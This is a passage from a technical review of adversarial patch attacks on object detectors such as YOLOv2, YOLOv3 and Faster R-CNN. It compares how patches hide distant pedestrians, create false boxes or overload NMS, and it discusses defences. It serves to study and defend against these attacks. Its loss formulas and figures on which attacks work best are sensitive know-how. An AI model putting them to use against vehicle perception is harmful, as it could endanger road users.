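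The attack also worked on street scenes. Saha and colleagues tested the same YOLOv2 model, without retraining it, on square crops from KITTI, a dataset of images recorded from a car. AP fell from 59.0% to 31.8% for cars and from 51.7% to 34.2% for people.

When the AP for persons falls, the detector may still draw boxes around them but give them different labels. The main attack leaves objectness alone, and the class probabilities of a YOLOv2 box add up to 1, so lowering the probability of "person" raises that of other classes. Saha and colleagues showed in a separate experiment that patches can change the labels of distant objects. They took pictures without any object of a target class, optimised a patch for each picture to change the labels of the real objects to that class, and scored the detector as if the false labels were correct. The mAP on these labels rose from 0 to 18.61%. When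 they attacked objectness instead of class probability, mAP fell from 76.04% to 58.49%, a slightly smaller drop than in the main attack, even though they allowed 2,000 iterations per picture instead of 250.

Saha and colleagues also claim that their patches hide one class without affecting the detection of others, but they did not measure this. For each patch, they report AP only for the class under attack, and they also selected the test pictures by that class. Testing the claim would require, for example, the AP for cars with the patch that hides pedestrians. Their example pictures show some cases, but too few to establish how often detection of other classes gets worse.

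### The three methods on one detector

Labarbarie and colleagues tested the three methods under the same conditions, on YOLOv2 and PASCAL VOC. Each patch measured 100 × 100 pixels, started black and had to stay within valid pixel values. They placed it in the top left corner of a 416 × 416 image and kept only images in which it touched no object of interest. The optimisation ran for 100,000 iterations. They then measured AP for persons at a confidence threshold of 0.0005.

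They repeated the measurement with a YOLOv2 that had different weights, and again with the original detector but with the patch in the bottom right corner. The second corner required a different selection of pictures, because objects must not touch the patch there either, and this changes the clean score:

| Test | Method | AP with boxes on the patch | AP without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights and position (clean AP 76.13) | DPatch | 71.42 | 75.01 |
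| | Lee and Kolter | 10.56 | 74.36 |
| | Saha and colleagues | 59.36 | 59.47 |
| Other weights | DPatch | 73.34 | 75.25 |
| | Lee and Kolter | 60.35 | 75.42 |
| | Saha and colleagues | 75.55 | 75.55 |
| Patch moved to the bottom right (clean AP 80.01) | DPatch | 70.61 | 77.87 |
| | Lee and Kolter | 53.02 | 78.73 |
| | Saha and colleagues | 74.28 | 75.87 |

Lee and Kolter's method lowers ordinary AP the most, by 65.6 points at the original position, but the drop is only 1.8 points when boxes on the patch are excluded. Saha and colleagues' method lowers AP by 16.8 points, and excluding boxes on the patch changes that figure by only 0.1. The ranking of the two methods therefore depends on whether the evaluator counts false boxes on the patch.

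A score of 10.56% does not require many false boxes. If r is 0.74 and m is the number of false "person" boxes per real person that rank above all the real ones, setting r²/(r + m) equal to 10.56% gives an m of about 4.5. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the formula assumes that the detector makes no other false boxes. Several boxes of different shapes can survive NMS on one patch, so a number of this size is plausible.

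DPatch looks nearly harmless here, consistent with Lee and Kolter's finding that it becomes weak once pixel values have to be valid. However, AP for persons may understate its effect. DPatch is optimized to make the detector find one object of a set class on the patch, and if that class is not "person", the false boxes do not affect the score.

The result for Saha and colleagues' method is the best evidence in the table that a patch can disrupt the detection of objects it does not touch. No person overlaps the patch, false boxes on the patch contribute almost nothing to the drop in AP, and plain and noisy patches had no effect in the original study. The size of the effect is less certain, because Saha and colleagues' universal patch for persons lowered AP by 10.2 points, while Labarbarie and colleagues' version lowered it by 16.8 on a different selection of pictures from the same dataset.

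### Whether the low threshold hides missed objects

Labarbarie and colleagues conclude that Lee and Kolter's patch competes to be the salient object in the picture and has only a limited contextual effect. In their own set-up, the results support the claim about salience better than the claim about context. At a confidence threshold of 0.0005, AP barely changes when the scores of real persons fall, as long as they still rank above the detector's false boxes. The AP of 74.36% therefore shows that the patch did not push many persons down among the background boxes, but it may still have lowered their scores enough for a car using a threshold of 0.5 to miss them.

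The re-measurement differs from Lee and Kolter's original experiment in other ways too. They attacked YOLOv3 rather than YOLOv2, optimised the patch for three times as long, and varied its position, size, angle and brightness during training. They also measured 80 classes, and a drop across so many is hard to attribute to false boxes on the patch. Quite possibly, their method mostly adds false person boxes on YOLOv2 and also makes YOLOv3 miss objects.

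Their results at different confidence thresholds are inconclusive. The clipped patch removed a larger share of the clean mAP at 0.5 than at 0.001, which could be because true boxes lost confidence. But false boxes on the patch that score well above 0.5 could have the same effect, because they stay in the list while the threshold removes weaker true boxes.

A later study of YOLOv3 counted boxes at a threshold of 0.5 instead of computing AP. Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022), in *Suppress with a Patch*, optimised universal patches on COCO to lower objectness across the whole picture. For each of 5,000 test pictures they compared the number of boxes with the adversarial patch, n_adv, to the number with a white patch of the same size in the same place, n_white:

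ASR = average of max(0, 1 − n_adv / n_white)

If the detector returns four boxes with the white patch and one with the adversarial patch, the picture contributes 0.75 to the average success rate. A false box on the patch raises n_adv and so lowers the success rate, whereas it would increase a drop in AP. The strongest patches, at 100 × 100 pixels, reached a success rate of 73.5% at random positions, so on average nearly three quarters of the boxes disappeared. False boxes on the patch cannot have inflated that figure.

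This shows that a patch with valid pixel values can remove most of YOLOv3's detections at a realistic threshold, but not how many of the lost detections were of objects away from the patch. A randomly placed patch sometimes lies on an object. The white patch controls for the hidden pixels, but an adversarial patch on part of a person can reduce detection more than a white one in the same place. The rate also counts boxes without matching them to labelled objects, so some of the lost boxes may have been false detections.

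The objectives also differ: Pavlitskaya and colleagues' patch lowers objectness everywhere, which penalises boxes on the patch, whereas Lee and Kolter's maximises the training loss, which can reward them. The high success rate of Pavlitskaya and colleagues' patch therefore does not prove that Lee and Kolter's hides objects. Testing this would require running Lee and Kolter's patch on YOLOv3 with no object touching the patch and counting the objects lost at a threshold of 0.5.

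### Moving the patch or changing the weights

In the re-measurement, the effect on distant persons was much smaller when the network's weights or the patch's position changed. On a network with different weights, Saha and colleagues' patch gave an AP of 75.55%, close to the original network's clean score of 76.13%. The paper gives no separate clean score for the second network, so differences of a point or less mean little. With boxes on the patch excluded, the patch lowered AP by 4.1 points in the opposite corner, compared with 16.7 in its original position.

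Changing the detector's weights or the patch's position weakened the false boxes less than it weakened the patch's effect on distant objects. With other weights, Lee and Kolter's patch still lowered ordinary AP to 60.35%, and excluding the boxes on the patch raised it back to 75.42%. With the patch in the opposite corner, the gap between the two scores was 25.7 points. A patch that resembles an object to one detector apparently still does, to some extent, after such changes. Hiding a person far from the patch seems to depend on finer details of the network.

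The poor result for the moved patch partly reflects how Labarbarie and colleagues trained it. In tests by Pavlitskaya and colleagues, a patch trained only at the centre of the picture had a success rate of 95% there, but a shift of as little as one pixel reduced it to around 18%. When they trained the patch at random positions, it reached 72.1% across the picture, and 73.5% when the position also varied within each batch of training pictures. That difference is small compared with the variation of up to 3.75 points between runs that differed only in their random seed. When they trained the patch within a window around the centre that grew during training, it reached 68.3% to 69.2%.

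An attacker can therefore make a patch much more robust by varying its position during training, although the patch loses some strength at any one spot. Saha and colleagues trained their patches in one corner. Varying the position might also make those patches work better elsewhere, but neither they nor Labarbarie and colleagues tried it.

Liu and colleagues had reported that the position of a DPatch makes no difference. mAP was 25.14% with a bicycle patch trained in a fixed corner and 25.51% with one trained and tested at random positions. This fits with Pavlitskaya and colleagues' results, because the second patch was trained at random positions. The comparison doesn't show that a patch trained in a fixed corner would still work if moved.

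Random positions do not solve the problem of different weights. In *Carpet-bombing patch*, Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues (2022), some of whom also worked on the re-measurement, optimised a patch to disturb the image classifier Darknet-19. They then gradually turned that classifier into YOLOv2 by training it on PASCAL VOC, and saved the network every 300 iterations. The patch's effect on the last layer shrank very quickly, and after 600 iterations it disturbed largely different features. They could still make a new patch for each saved version, so the old patch weakened because the weights had changed, not because the network had become more robust.

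With a patch on the wall beside the road, an attacker who has the exact weights of a car's detector is therefore much more likely to make it miss pedestrians than an attacker who has only a similar detector. Ordinary AP would understate this difference, because some of the false boxes also appear when the patch is used on a detector it wasn't trained against.

### A patch optimised without labels

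The same paper describes a patch whose loss does not mention objects, boxes or classes. It maximises the distance between the features that the network computes with and without the patch:

maximise over z the sum over k of ‖(f(x')_k − f(x)_k) · m'‖

Here f(x)_k is the k-th feature map for the clean picture x, x' is the picture with the patch, and m' is a mask that is 0 at the patch's location and 1 everywhere else. The mask excludes features at the patch's location from the objective, so the optimisation has to change features in the rest of the picture.

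For detection, the researchers applied this to the last layer of Darknet-19, the part of YOLOv2 that computes features. The patch again measured 100 × 100 pixels and sat in the top left corner, away from the objects, and they removed detections that overlapped it. The mAP fell from 72.77% to 59.04%. Saha and colleagues' universal attack lowered it to 52.29% under the same conditions. That drop of 20.5 points nearly matches the 20.6 points in the original paper, so a second group has reproduced at least the average effect of that attack.

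The feature patch is weaker, but it needs much less information, although the attacker still needs the network's weights. The patch also worked when the researchers optimised it on pictures from other datasets. mAP fell to 64.33% with ImageNet, a large collection of photographs for classification, and to 63.10% with Cityscapes, a set of street scenes.

This result weakens the argument that a patch harms the detection of distant objects only by producing a false box that outcompetes them, because the loss does not reward such a box and the score excludes it. However, the score combines missed objects with false boxes elsewhere in the picture, and the paper does not count the two separately. A general disturbance of the features could well produce both.

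### Newer detectors

All of the results that exclude boxes on the patch come from YOLOv2, a detector from 2016. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to repeat the comparison on a current detector. Several recent papers come close, but their experiments test something else.

MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, attacked YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and the transformer detector YOLOS. Their method uses only the detector's output scores and searches for the patch's content, position and size together. They counted an attack as successful if the highest confidence for the picture's top class dropped by at least 0.25 and ended at 0.10 or below. Attacks succeeded in 77.5% of pictures for YOLOv5, 89.7% for Faster R-CNN and 59.1% for YOLOS. But the search considers how close each position is to an object and tends to favour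 areas that contain objects, so the patch may lie on its target. The paper does not report separate results for patches that touch no object.

Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, tested YOLOv10. They pasted a patch onto each person with probability one half and sometimes added another at a random position. Even plain grey patches lowered AP from 0.59 to 0.52, presumably because they hide part of the person. About half of the people carry no patch, so the same images could be used to measure how well those people are detected, but the paper reports only one AP for everyone.

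YOLOv10 also no longer has an objectness score, so Bayer and colleagues had to optimise their patches against the confidence for "person" instead. On such a detector, an attack like that of Pavlitskaya and colleagues would have to target class probability rather than objectness.

A third paper, *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025), does include tests of YOLOv5 with patches in the background. However, the patches are meant to create false detections, so the tests provide little evidence about missed objects.

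*Attack Anything* (2024) covers many more detectors, though it changes the entire background of a picture rather than a small region. On COCO, random noise in the background lowered the mAP of YOLOv3 from 0.661 to 0.574, and a background optimised on Faster R-CNN lowered it to 0.540, so about 70% of the drop occurred with noise alone. Mask R-CNN, a relative of Faster R-CNN, scored 0.587 on clean pictures, 0.487 with noise and 0.403 with the optimised background, so noise caused a little over half of the drop. In Saha and colleagues' experiments, a noise patch in one corner had no such effect. Comparing attacked pictures with clean ones therefore reveals less about the effect of the adversarial content when the attack changes a larger area.

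## False detections on and around the patch

When Labarbarie and colleagues tested Lee and Kolter's method on YOLOv2, nearly all of the drop in AP for persons came from false boxes on the patch. Such boxes matter even if the detector still finds every real pedestrian, because a car may brake for someone who is not there. Researchers have produced them on and around small patches, and in principle they can appear anywhere in the image. Attacks that slightly change the whole image produce the most false boxes.

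### One false object on the patch

In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) introduced a "creation attack", in which they optimised a sticker to make YOLOv2 report a stop sign where there was none. During optimisation, they pasted the sticker at random positions in the scene. They first raised a box's objectness until it passed 0.2, and then raised the probability of "stop sign". Their version of YOLOv2 keeps a box if the product of the two exceeds 0.1, so a box with an objectness of 0.2 needs a class probability above 0.5. The loss has no term for real objects, so hiding them does not lower it.

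Eykholt and colleagues tested the sticker printed on paper and gave no score for a digital version. When they put several copies on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed them from within 10 feet (3 metres), YOLOv2 detected stop signs in 25% to 79% of the frames, depending on the video. They call these results preliminary. The attack was sensitive to the sticker's size, its surroundings and the camera's movement, presumably because they had simulated fewer variations than for their other attacks. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) describes similar attacks that cause false detections of people, traffic lights and stop signs.

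Liu and colleagues' bicycle patch is the closest digital equivalent to Eykholt and colleagues' stickers, but besides adding a false bicycle, it affected the detection of sofas and aeroplanes. Eykholt and colleagues did not report whether their stickers affected the detection of other objects in the room.

### Many false boxes around small patches

Li, Bian and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors*, put several patches in the background of each picture and optimised them for that picture alone. The patches change the original pixels by only roughly 8 brightness levels out of 255 for one-stage detectors, and by less for Faster R-CNN, so a person would hardly notice them. Each patch starts some distance from the objects, at about a fifth of an object's size, and grows during optimisation.

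The attack combines three losses. The wrong-class loss raises the score of an incorrect class for each object that the detector finds. The shifted-box loss pushes the boxes of those objects out of place. The false-box loss applies only to boxes that touch no labelled object and have an IoU above 0.1 with a patch. It raises the score of their most likely object class, so it favors false boxes only on and around the patches.

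Li and colleagues tested each loss on 2,000 COCO pictures. The table gives mAP for four of their thirteen detectors, with the name of the underlying network in brackets:

| Detector | Clean | Random noise | Wrong-class loss | Shifted-box loss | False-box loss | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (VGG16) | 62.4 | 62.5 | 50.7 | 51.2 | 50.7 | 41.9 |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-152) | 70.0 | 69.1 | 38.3 | 42.3 | 56.0 | 36.8 |
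| SSD (VGG16) | 48.3 | 47.8 | 36.9 | 31.0 | 26.2 | 24.5 |
| YOLOv2 (MobileNet) | 46.6 | 45.4 | 35.7 | 26.9 | 23.6 | 22.3 |

On seven of the eight one-stage detectors, the false-box loss lowered mAP more than either of the losses aimed at real objects. On Faster R-CNN, the false-box loss was never stronger than the wrong-class loss, and with the deeper networks it was much weaker. The attack on Faster R-CNN targets only the region proposal network. The second stage classifies every proposal again and can still label a false one as background, which probably explains the difference.

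Li and colleagues conclude that the attack removes correct detections and adds many false ones. Their example pictures show both effects, but they report only mAP. They don't count lost and false detections separately or exclude boxes on the patches, so the size of each effect is unknown.

Another of their tests gives a partial answer. They changed the false-box loss to reward only false persons, and the mAP of YOLOv2 fell from 46.6% to 38.7%. False person boxes can account for at most 1.25 of those 7.9 points, and random noise lowered mAP by 1.2 points, so most of the drop must have come from worse detection of other classes.

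The same arithmetic undermines their conclusion that false objects of a chosen class are harder to create. They base it on the person attack, which lowered mAP by only about 8% of its clean value on average, compared with 38% for false boxes of any class. But mAP is an average over 80 classes, so even a great many false persons would barely change it. AP for persons, or a count of false persons, would have been a better test.

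With the losses aimed at real objects, mAP fell less when the patches were farther from the objects. With Faster R-CNN (VGG16), the attack also affected small objects more, lowering the score for the smallest of four size groups from 19.5% to 4.4%, but for the largest only from 64.1% to 60.7%. A distant pedestrian, who appears small in the picture, may therefore be easier to hide than a nearby one.

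### False boxes across the whole image

In *TOG*, Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) created false objects all over the picture by changing pixels across the whole image, each by at most about 8 brightness levels out of 255. Their fabrication attack uses the detector's output on the clean picture as the correct answer and maximises the training loss against it. Lee and Kolter do almost the same with a patch, but they use the true labels.

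The structure of the loss probably explains why this objective leads to false boxes. In a picture with three objects, only three of YOLOv3's 10,647 candidate boxes are responsible for an object, and the other 10,644 should have an objectness of zero. Hiding the objects increases three terms of the objectness loss, whereas raising objectness over the background can increase thousands. A follow-up, *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020), uses only the objectness part of the loss to fabricate objects.

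The attack reduced the mAP of one version of YOLOv3 on PASCAL VOC from 83.43% to 1.41%. An attack designed to make all objects vanish reduced it to 0.31%. Chow and colleagues attribute the first drop to lost precision and the second to lost recall, though the two would be hard to tell apart from mAP alone.

NMS normally removes most surplus boxes, but it can only delete boxes that overlap. Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Daedalus*, therefore made the false boxes small as well as confident. For each box of the attacked classes, their preferred loss is

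(score − 1)² + (box area / image area)²

which is lowest for a tiny box with a score of 1. On YOLOv3, up to 99.9% of the boxes that remained after NMS were false. At all but the weakest settings, mAP fell to 0.

In *Phantom Sponges*, Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) flooded the detector with boxes to slow it down. They optimised a single perturbation, covering the whole image, to work on any picture. On clean street scenes, YOLOv5 passed about 80 candidates to NMS. With the perturbation, it passed 19,200 and found only 18% of the objects it had found before. A version with an extra loss term to preserve the original detections produced 9,000 candidates and kept 77% of the objects.

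In *Overload*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) also perturbed the whole image, but they dropped the terms for box size and overlap and only raised the scores. For over 90% of their images, the small version of YOLOv5 passed more than 20,000 of its 25,200 possible candidates to NMS.

None of these attacks shows that a patch can create false boxes far from itself, because the altered pixels can lie directly under the boxes. Two observations suggest that creating distant boxes is difficult. Wang and colleagues also tried to change as few pixels as possible, but ended up changing most of them. Their explanation is that grid cells without altered pixels may still produce normal detections. When Shapira and colleagues rewarded their attack for preserving real objects, the phantom boxes moved to the sides of the picture, leaving the centre, where the objects usually are, free of them.

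A patch seems to create false boxes only near the pixels it alters, but it can lower the score of a real object some distance away. This is plausible because creating a false box requires making background look like an object, while hiding a real object only requires pushing its score below the threshold. Counting the false boxes that share no pixels with a patch would test this directly.

### When a false box removes a real one

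NMS can delete a correct box if a higher-scoring box of the same class overlaps it enough. Suppose the detector places a 40 × 100 pixel box exactly around a pedestrian, with a score of 0.72. A patch beside her causes a false "person" box of the same size, 14 pixels to the left, with a score of 0.9. The two boxes share 26 × 100 = 2,600 pixels and together cover 5,400, so their IoU is 0.48. This is above the NMS limit of 0.45, the default that Shapira and colleagues use, so NMS deletes the correct box. It is also below the IoU of 0.5 needed for the false box to count as detecting her, so the evaluator records a missed pedestrian.

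Small changes to this example prevent the miss. If the false box is 10 pixels to the left, the IoU is 0.6. NMS still deletes the correct box, but the false one now fits well enough to count as a correct detection. At 20 pixels, the IoU is 0.33 and both boxes survive. With these limits, only shifts of about 14 or 15 pixels cause a miss, although the range would be different if her own box fitted less well. A false box of 300 × 300 pixels that contains her completely has an IoU of only 4% with her box, so it does not delete it. A false "car" box of any size does not delete it either.

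NMS therefore cannot explain losses far from any false box, and it probably does not explain most of the losses in *Phantom Sponges*. Those attacks tend to produce small false boxes, which have a low IoU with a car or a pedestrian. The perturbation more likely lowered the scores of the real objects, since it covers them too.

A limit on the number of boxes can remove a correct box at any distance from the patch. Faster R-CNN, for example, keeps only the 300 proposals with the highest objectness scores. If a pedestrian's best proposal ranks 40th in the clean picture, 261 higher-scoring false proposals push it to 301st, and the detector never classifies it. If it ranks 290th, 11 are enough.

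Li and colleagues describe false proposals moving ahead of correct ones in the ranking, but they do not count how many objects drop off the list. A single small patch may not be able to produce 261 extra proposals. Faster R-CNN also applies NMS to its proposals, which removes near-duplicates on the patch. Several proposals usually fit the same pedestrian, and the false ones would have to displace all that are good enough before the detector missed that pedestrian. Objects with low-ranking proposals, perhaps small or partly hidden ones, are more at risk.

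An engineer who tries to protect a detector from flooding by limiting the number of candidates that enter NMS could create the same problem. Both Shapira and colleagues and Chen and colleagues warn that such a limit can make the detector lose real objects. This happens when enough phantom boxes have higher scores than the real object's box. Suppose the limit is 1,000, the attack adds 9,000 phantom boxes, and a pedestrian's box has a score of 0.72. If the phantom boxes score 0.3, the pedestrian's box stays near the top and enters NMS. If they score 0.9, it drops below rank 9,000 and is discarded. The loss in *Phantom Sponges* stops rewarding a box once its score passes the threshold of 0.25, so many of its phantom boxes may score too low to displace a confident detection. *Overload* keeps raising the scores and would probably do more harm to a detector with such a limit.

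If the number of candidate boxes isn't limited, the extra boxes slow detection. In the worst case, NMS compares every pair of boxes, which takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n boxes. That is 3,160 comparisons for 80 candidates and about 184 million for 19,200. This growth is quadratic, as Chen and colleagues' timings confirm, although Shapira and colleagues call it factorial.

On a Jetson NX, a small computer for running detectors inside devices, *Overload* increased the time per picture from 23 to 230 milliseconds. A camera that records 30 frames per second delivers about seven frames in that time. If the system drops the frames that arrive while it is busy, it analyses only about one in seven and misses every object in the rest, including those far from the phantom boxes. A time limit does not always solve this, as Chen and colleagues point out, because some systems skip the remaining pictures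 in a batch when time runs out.

Faster hardware reduces the delay. On an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor, the time rose only from 16 to 54 milliseconds. Chen and colleagues say that the attack does not apply directly to detectors without NMS, such as DETR. They did not try to produce the effect with a printed patch, which they leave to future work.

### Whether missed objects do more harm

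Saha and colleagues seem right that missing a pedestrian is worse than producing a single false box on a wall. An unnecessary stop is usually less dangerous than a collision, and a false pedestrian outside the car's path may not affect its driving.

Li and colleagues consider false positives as important as missed detections, and give the example of a traffic-monitoring system that reports so many false pedestrians that people stop trusting it. Wang and colleagues say the false positive rate is critical in stock-keeping and military target recognition, and Eykholt and colleagues suggest that stickers could overwhelm a road-sign detector. These concerns are reasonable, but they are not measurements of how cars brake or how long operators keep responding to false alarms.

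A control system can also filter out brief errors. Eykholt and colleagues expect a real system to base its decisions on the majority of predictions rather than a few frames. It would then ignore a false stop sign that appears in 25% of the frames but respond to one that appears in 79%. The same filter protects a pedestrian whom the detector misses only now and then, so filtering does not support either side of the argument.

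The best evidence against Saha and colleagues' view comes from tracking. A driving system follows each object from frame to frame and records it as a track. Every false box can start a new track, which takes computing time. *SlowPerception* (2024) tested this with a projector that cast perturbations into driving scenes, while a camera recorded them from the viewpoint of an approaching car. On average, the tracker had to follow 1,918 tracks and perception took 2.5 seconds. At 50 km/h a car travels about 35 metres in that time, so a pedestrian the detector finds may be in almost as much danger as one it misses.

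*SlowTrack* (2023), an earlier attack on detection and tracking together, reports a vehicle crash rate of 95% but states that it is still unclear whether the attack works in the physical world. These results show that a large number of false boxes can be as dangerous as missed objects. They do not show this for one false object on a patch or for a printed patch that produces a handful of boxes.

False objects are also easier to check than missing ones, because the system has a box to examine. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Connecting the Dots*, test whether each region that Faster R-CNN classifies fits the rest of the scene. In most of their experiments, the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for a test that perfectly separates attacked regions from normal ones, was above 0.95. Such a test would probably flag a stop sign on an office cupboard, but it might miss a false pedestrian on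 a pavement. Li, Zhu and colleagues also assume that nobody attacks the region proposals, although Li, Bian and colleagues had already done so.

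## What happens inside convolutional detectors

A patch may have high objectness, cause large changes in the network's features, or be bright on a gradient-based map, which estimates how much each region contributes to a particular output. These are different properties, and none directly measures what happened to a pedestrian the detector missed, though each can seem to show that the patch drew the detector's response away from the pedestrian.

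### Objectness on the patch

Lee and Kolter wanted to check that their patch changes the candidate boxes before NMS removes any, so they plotted the confidence of YOLOv3's boxes on a random picture with and without the patch. They also plotted boxes for the version of the patch with valid pixel values, and concluded that this version attracts most of the region proposals. YOLOv3 has no separate proposal stage, so they must mean its candidate boxes.

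The word "attracts" is misleading here because the centre of a candidate box cannot leave its grid cell. A patch of 100 × 100 pixels covers about 6% of the picture, so it contains the centres of roughly 600 of the 10,647 candidates. If a clean picture has 30 confident candidates, ten around each of three objects, and the patch makes 100 of those centred on it confident, then 77% of all confident boxes are centred on the patch, but each object still has its ten. The plots are evidence of suppression only if the boxes around real objects lose confidence, and a few example pictures cannot show how often that happens.

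YOLOv2 divides a 416 × 416 image into a 13 × 13 grid and predicts five boxes in each cell. For every cell, Labarbarie and colleagues averaged the objectness of its boxes over all test pictures and showed the averages as a coloured grid. They mapped the class probability of "person" in the same way, and made maps without a patch for comparison.

DPatch and the method of Lee and Kolter both concentrate objectness on the patch. Saha and colleagues' method lowers objectness around the patch, which is a little surprising because their loss does not include it. Objectness and the output their loss targets probably depend on many of the same features, so an attack on one also changes the other.

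The maps for "person" differ in a similar way. Saha and colleagues' patch pushes the probability close to zero in about 40 of the 169 cells, almost a quarter of the picture. The patch touches only 16 cells, so its influence extends beyond its edges. The other two methods change this map much less. With different network weights, or with the patch in the opposite corner, nearly all of the effect on the probability of "person" disappears.

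However, few people are centred in that corner quarter of the map, because no one in the test pictures touches the patch. Class probabilities also get no training signal over background, so their values there are hard to interpret. The 16.8-point drop in AP for the same patch is a better guide to how much detection suffered.

Averaging can also hide lost objects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one cell contains the centre of a pedestrian in 1 of every 100 pictures. In that picture, one of the cell's five boxes has an objectness of 0.9, while all its other boxes, across all the pictures, have 0.01. The cell's average is 0.0118, and it drops to 0.01 if the patch hides all these pedestrians. Now suppose that the patch produces a false object in its own cell in every picture, giving one box there an objectness of 0.9. That cell's average rises from 0.01 to 0.188, a change 100 times as large.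 On a colour scale that covers both changes, the loss of the pedestrians would be invisible. The maps for DPatch and Lee and Kolter's method therefore show high objectness on the patch, but they are weak evidence that distant objects kept their objectness.

Even in a single picture, the share of objectness on the patch says little about the pedestrian. The following invented values are for one box on the wall and one around her:

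| Picture | Objectness on the wall | Objectness of the pedestrian | Share on the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.01 | 0.90 | 1% |
| Patch adds a false object | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% |
| Patch adds a false object and hides her | 0.95 | 0.30 | 76% |
| Patch only hides her | 0.01 | 0.30 | 3% |

Adding a false object raises the wall's share of total objectness from 1% to 51% without lowering the pedestrian's objectness. When the patch only hides the pedestrian, the wall's share rises to 3% because the total falls while objectness on the wall stays the same.

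A better test would be to replace the features around the patch with those from the clean picture, run the remaining layers, and check whether the detector finds the pedestrian again. Neither Lee and Kolter nor Labarbarie and colleagues tried this.

### How far the features change

Pixels far from the centre of a unit's receptive field have little influence on the unit, and Luo and colleagues explain why by counting the paths from each pixel to the unit. In a one-dimensional network with ten layers, where each unit reads two neighbouring values, 252 paths lead to the output from the middle pixel of the field and only one from each pixel at the edge. If all weights are equal, a pixel's influence is proportional to its number of paths, which accounts for the Gaussian fall-off.

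Adding layers widens the effective receptive field, the region with non-negligible influence, more slowly than the theoretical one. For n layers with windows of 3 × 3 pixels and equal weights, the theoretical field is 2n + 1 pixels wide, whereas the standard deviation of the influence is

√(2n/3)

With 15 layers, the influence spreads 3.2 pixels in a field 31 pixels wide. With 60 layers, it spreads 6.3 pixels in a field of 121. The field is about four times as wide, but the influence spreads only twice as far. In artificial networks, Luo and colleagues found that the spread grew with the number of layers to the power of 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5. Subsampling widens the effective field considerably. Skip connections, which pass a layer's input around it, make the effective field smaller.

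A patch should therefore change nearby features much more than distant ones. The maps in *Carpet-bombing patch* are consistent with this, though Labarbarie and colleagues made them for image classifiers, not a detector. They optimised a patch to change the last features of the classifier ResNet-50 and, for comparison, optimised faint noise over the whole picture to do the same. They measured the distance between clean and attacked features in each cell and averaged it over 1,000 pictures.

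The patch mainly changed nearby features, while the noise changed features everywhere, as expected, because it alters pixels everywhere. The result for the patch is more informative because the loss rewarded only changes outside the patch. But the loss added up those changes, so a very large change next to the patch could count for as much as moderate changes across the picture. The map therefore shows where features were easiest to change, and a patch may be able to affect features farther away than the map suggests.

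This mostly local change reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.06% to 0.69%, while the noise reduced it to 16.13%. A ResNet classifier averages its final features over the whole picture, so extreme values in a few cells can determine the label. In YOLO, the same local change might leave a distant pedestrian's cell almost unchanged, so the classifier's collapse is weak evidence of whether a detector would miss the pedestrian. The researchers' method also lowered YOLOv2's mAP, but they show no feature-distance map for that network.

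The patch's effect on nearby features almost disappeared on ResNet-18, which the researchers had not used to make it. The patch reduced accuracy only from 70.14% to 62.99%, while the noise still reduced it to 33.19%. To check whether the patch transferred poorly because it changed the wrong feature channels, the researchers listed the 50 channels that changed most in each picture. Together, the patch's lists included only about 13% of all channels, while the noise's lists included nearly all of them. The researchers then optimised a patch for the channels that the noise changed most often. It changed those channels about ten times as much as before, but it did not transfer better. The choice of channels therefore does not explain the difference. The researchers suggest that the spatial pattern of the changes might, but the maps alone cannot establish that.

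### Unusually large features

A patch could partly overcome its weak connection to distant cells by producing very large values. A layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results, so a value 100 times as large can make up for a path 100 times as weak. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, found that universal patches usually produce such values in image classifiers, giving deep feature vectors a very large norm (the square root of the sum of a vector's squared values).

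Yu and colleagues' defence clips the norms of feature vectors, which usually means shortening any vector that exceeds a limit while keeping its direction. They report that this step has no parameters to train and adds very little computation. It made several networks more robust to white-box patches and kept satisfactory accuracy on clean pictures. This is better evidence of a cause than a map is, because the researchers changed the features and the patches became less effective. However, the result is for classifiers, which give the whole picture a single label that large values can dominate. Testing whether large norms also hide distant pedestrians would require clipping the norms in a detector and counting how many missing objects it detects again.

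*PatchGuard* (2020), another defence for classifiers, uses networks with small receptive fields, so a patch can alter only a few local features and has to make them abnormally high to change the label. For each class, the defence slides a window over the feature map, finds the region with the most evidence for that class and masks it. It also clips features, but the default limits are zero and infinity, so clipping removes negative values and only masking deals with large ones.

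This approach depends on the patch's influence staying in a small area. If a patch is p pixels wide, the units are s pixels apart and each has a receptive field r pixels wide, the patch can alter at most about (p + r − 1)/s units in each row of the grid, rounded up. With a 100-pixel patch and a spacing of 32 pixels, that is five units if the receptive field is 33 pixels wide. If the field is 400 pixels wide, it is 16, more than the 13 units in each row of YOLOv2's grid. In a fast detector, a mask covering every unit the patch might alter could cover most of the picture.

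*SpaNN* (2025) uses high activations to find patches that attack either detectors or classifiers. It applies a set of thresholds to the activations of the first convolutional layer and combines the resulting binary maps. Each unit in that layer receives input from only a few neighbouring pixels, so a high activation reflects the patch's own texture. It cannot indicate that the patch has weakened the detector's response to a pedestrian on the other side of the image.

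A patch can disrupt detection even when a classifier trained to recognise patches misses it. Saha and colleagues trained such a classifier, and it recognised their universal patches in 98.27% of the attacked pictures. They then made new patches with an extra loss that rewarded fooling this classifier. Its accuracy fell to 5.54%, but YOLOv2's mAP with the new patches was 57.66%, almost as low as the 56.24% with the original ones. A different classifier might still recognise the new patches, but the features this one used to recognise the original patches were apparently not needed to disrupt the detection of distant objects.

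### Maps of what a detection depends on

A gradient-based map starts from one output of the network, such as the confidence y of a box around a boat. Grad-CAM, a method made for image classifiers, first gives each feature channel k a weight. The weight is the average derivative of y with respect to that channel's activation A_k(i, j), taken over all positions (i, j):

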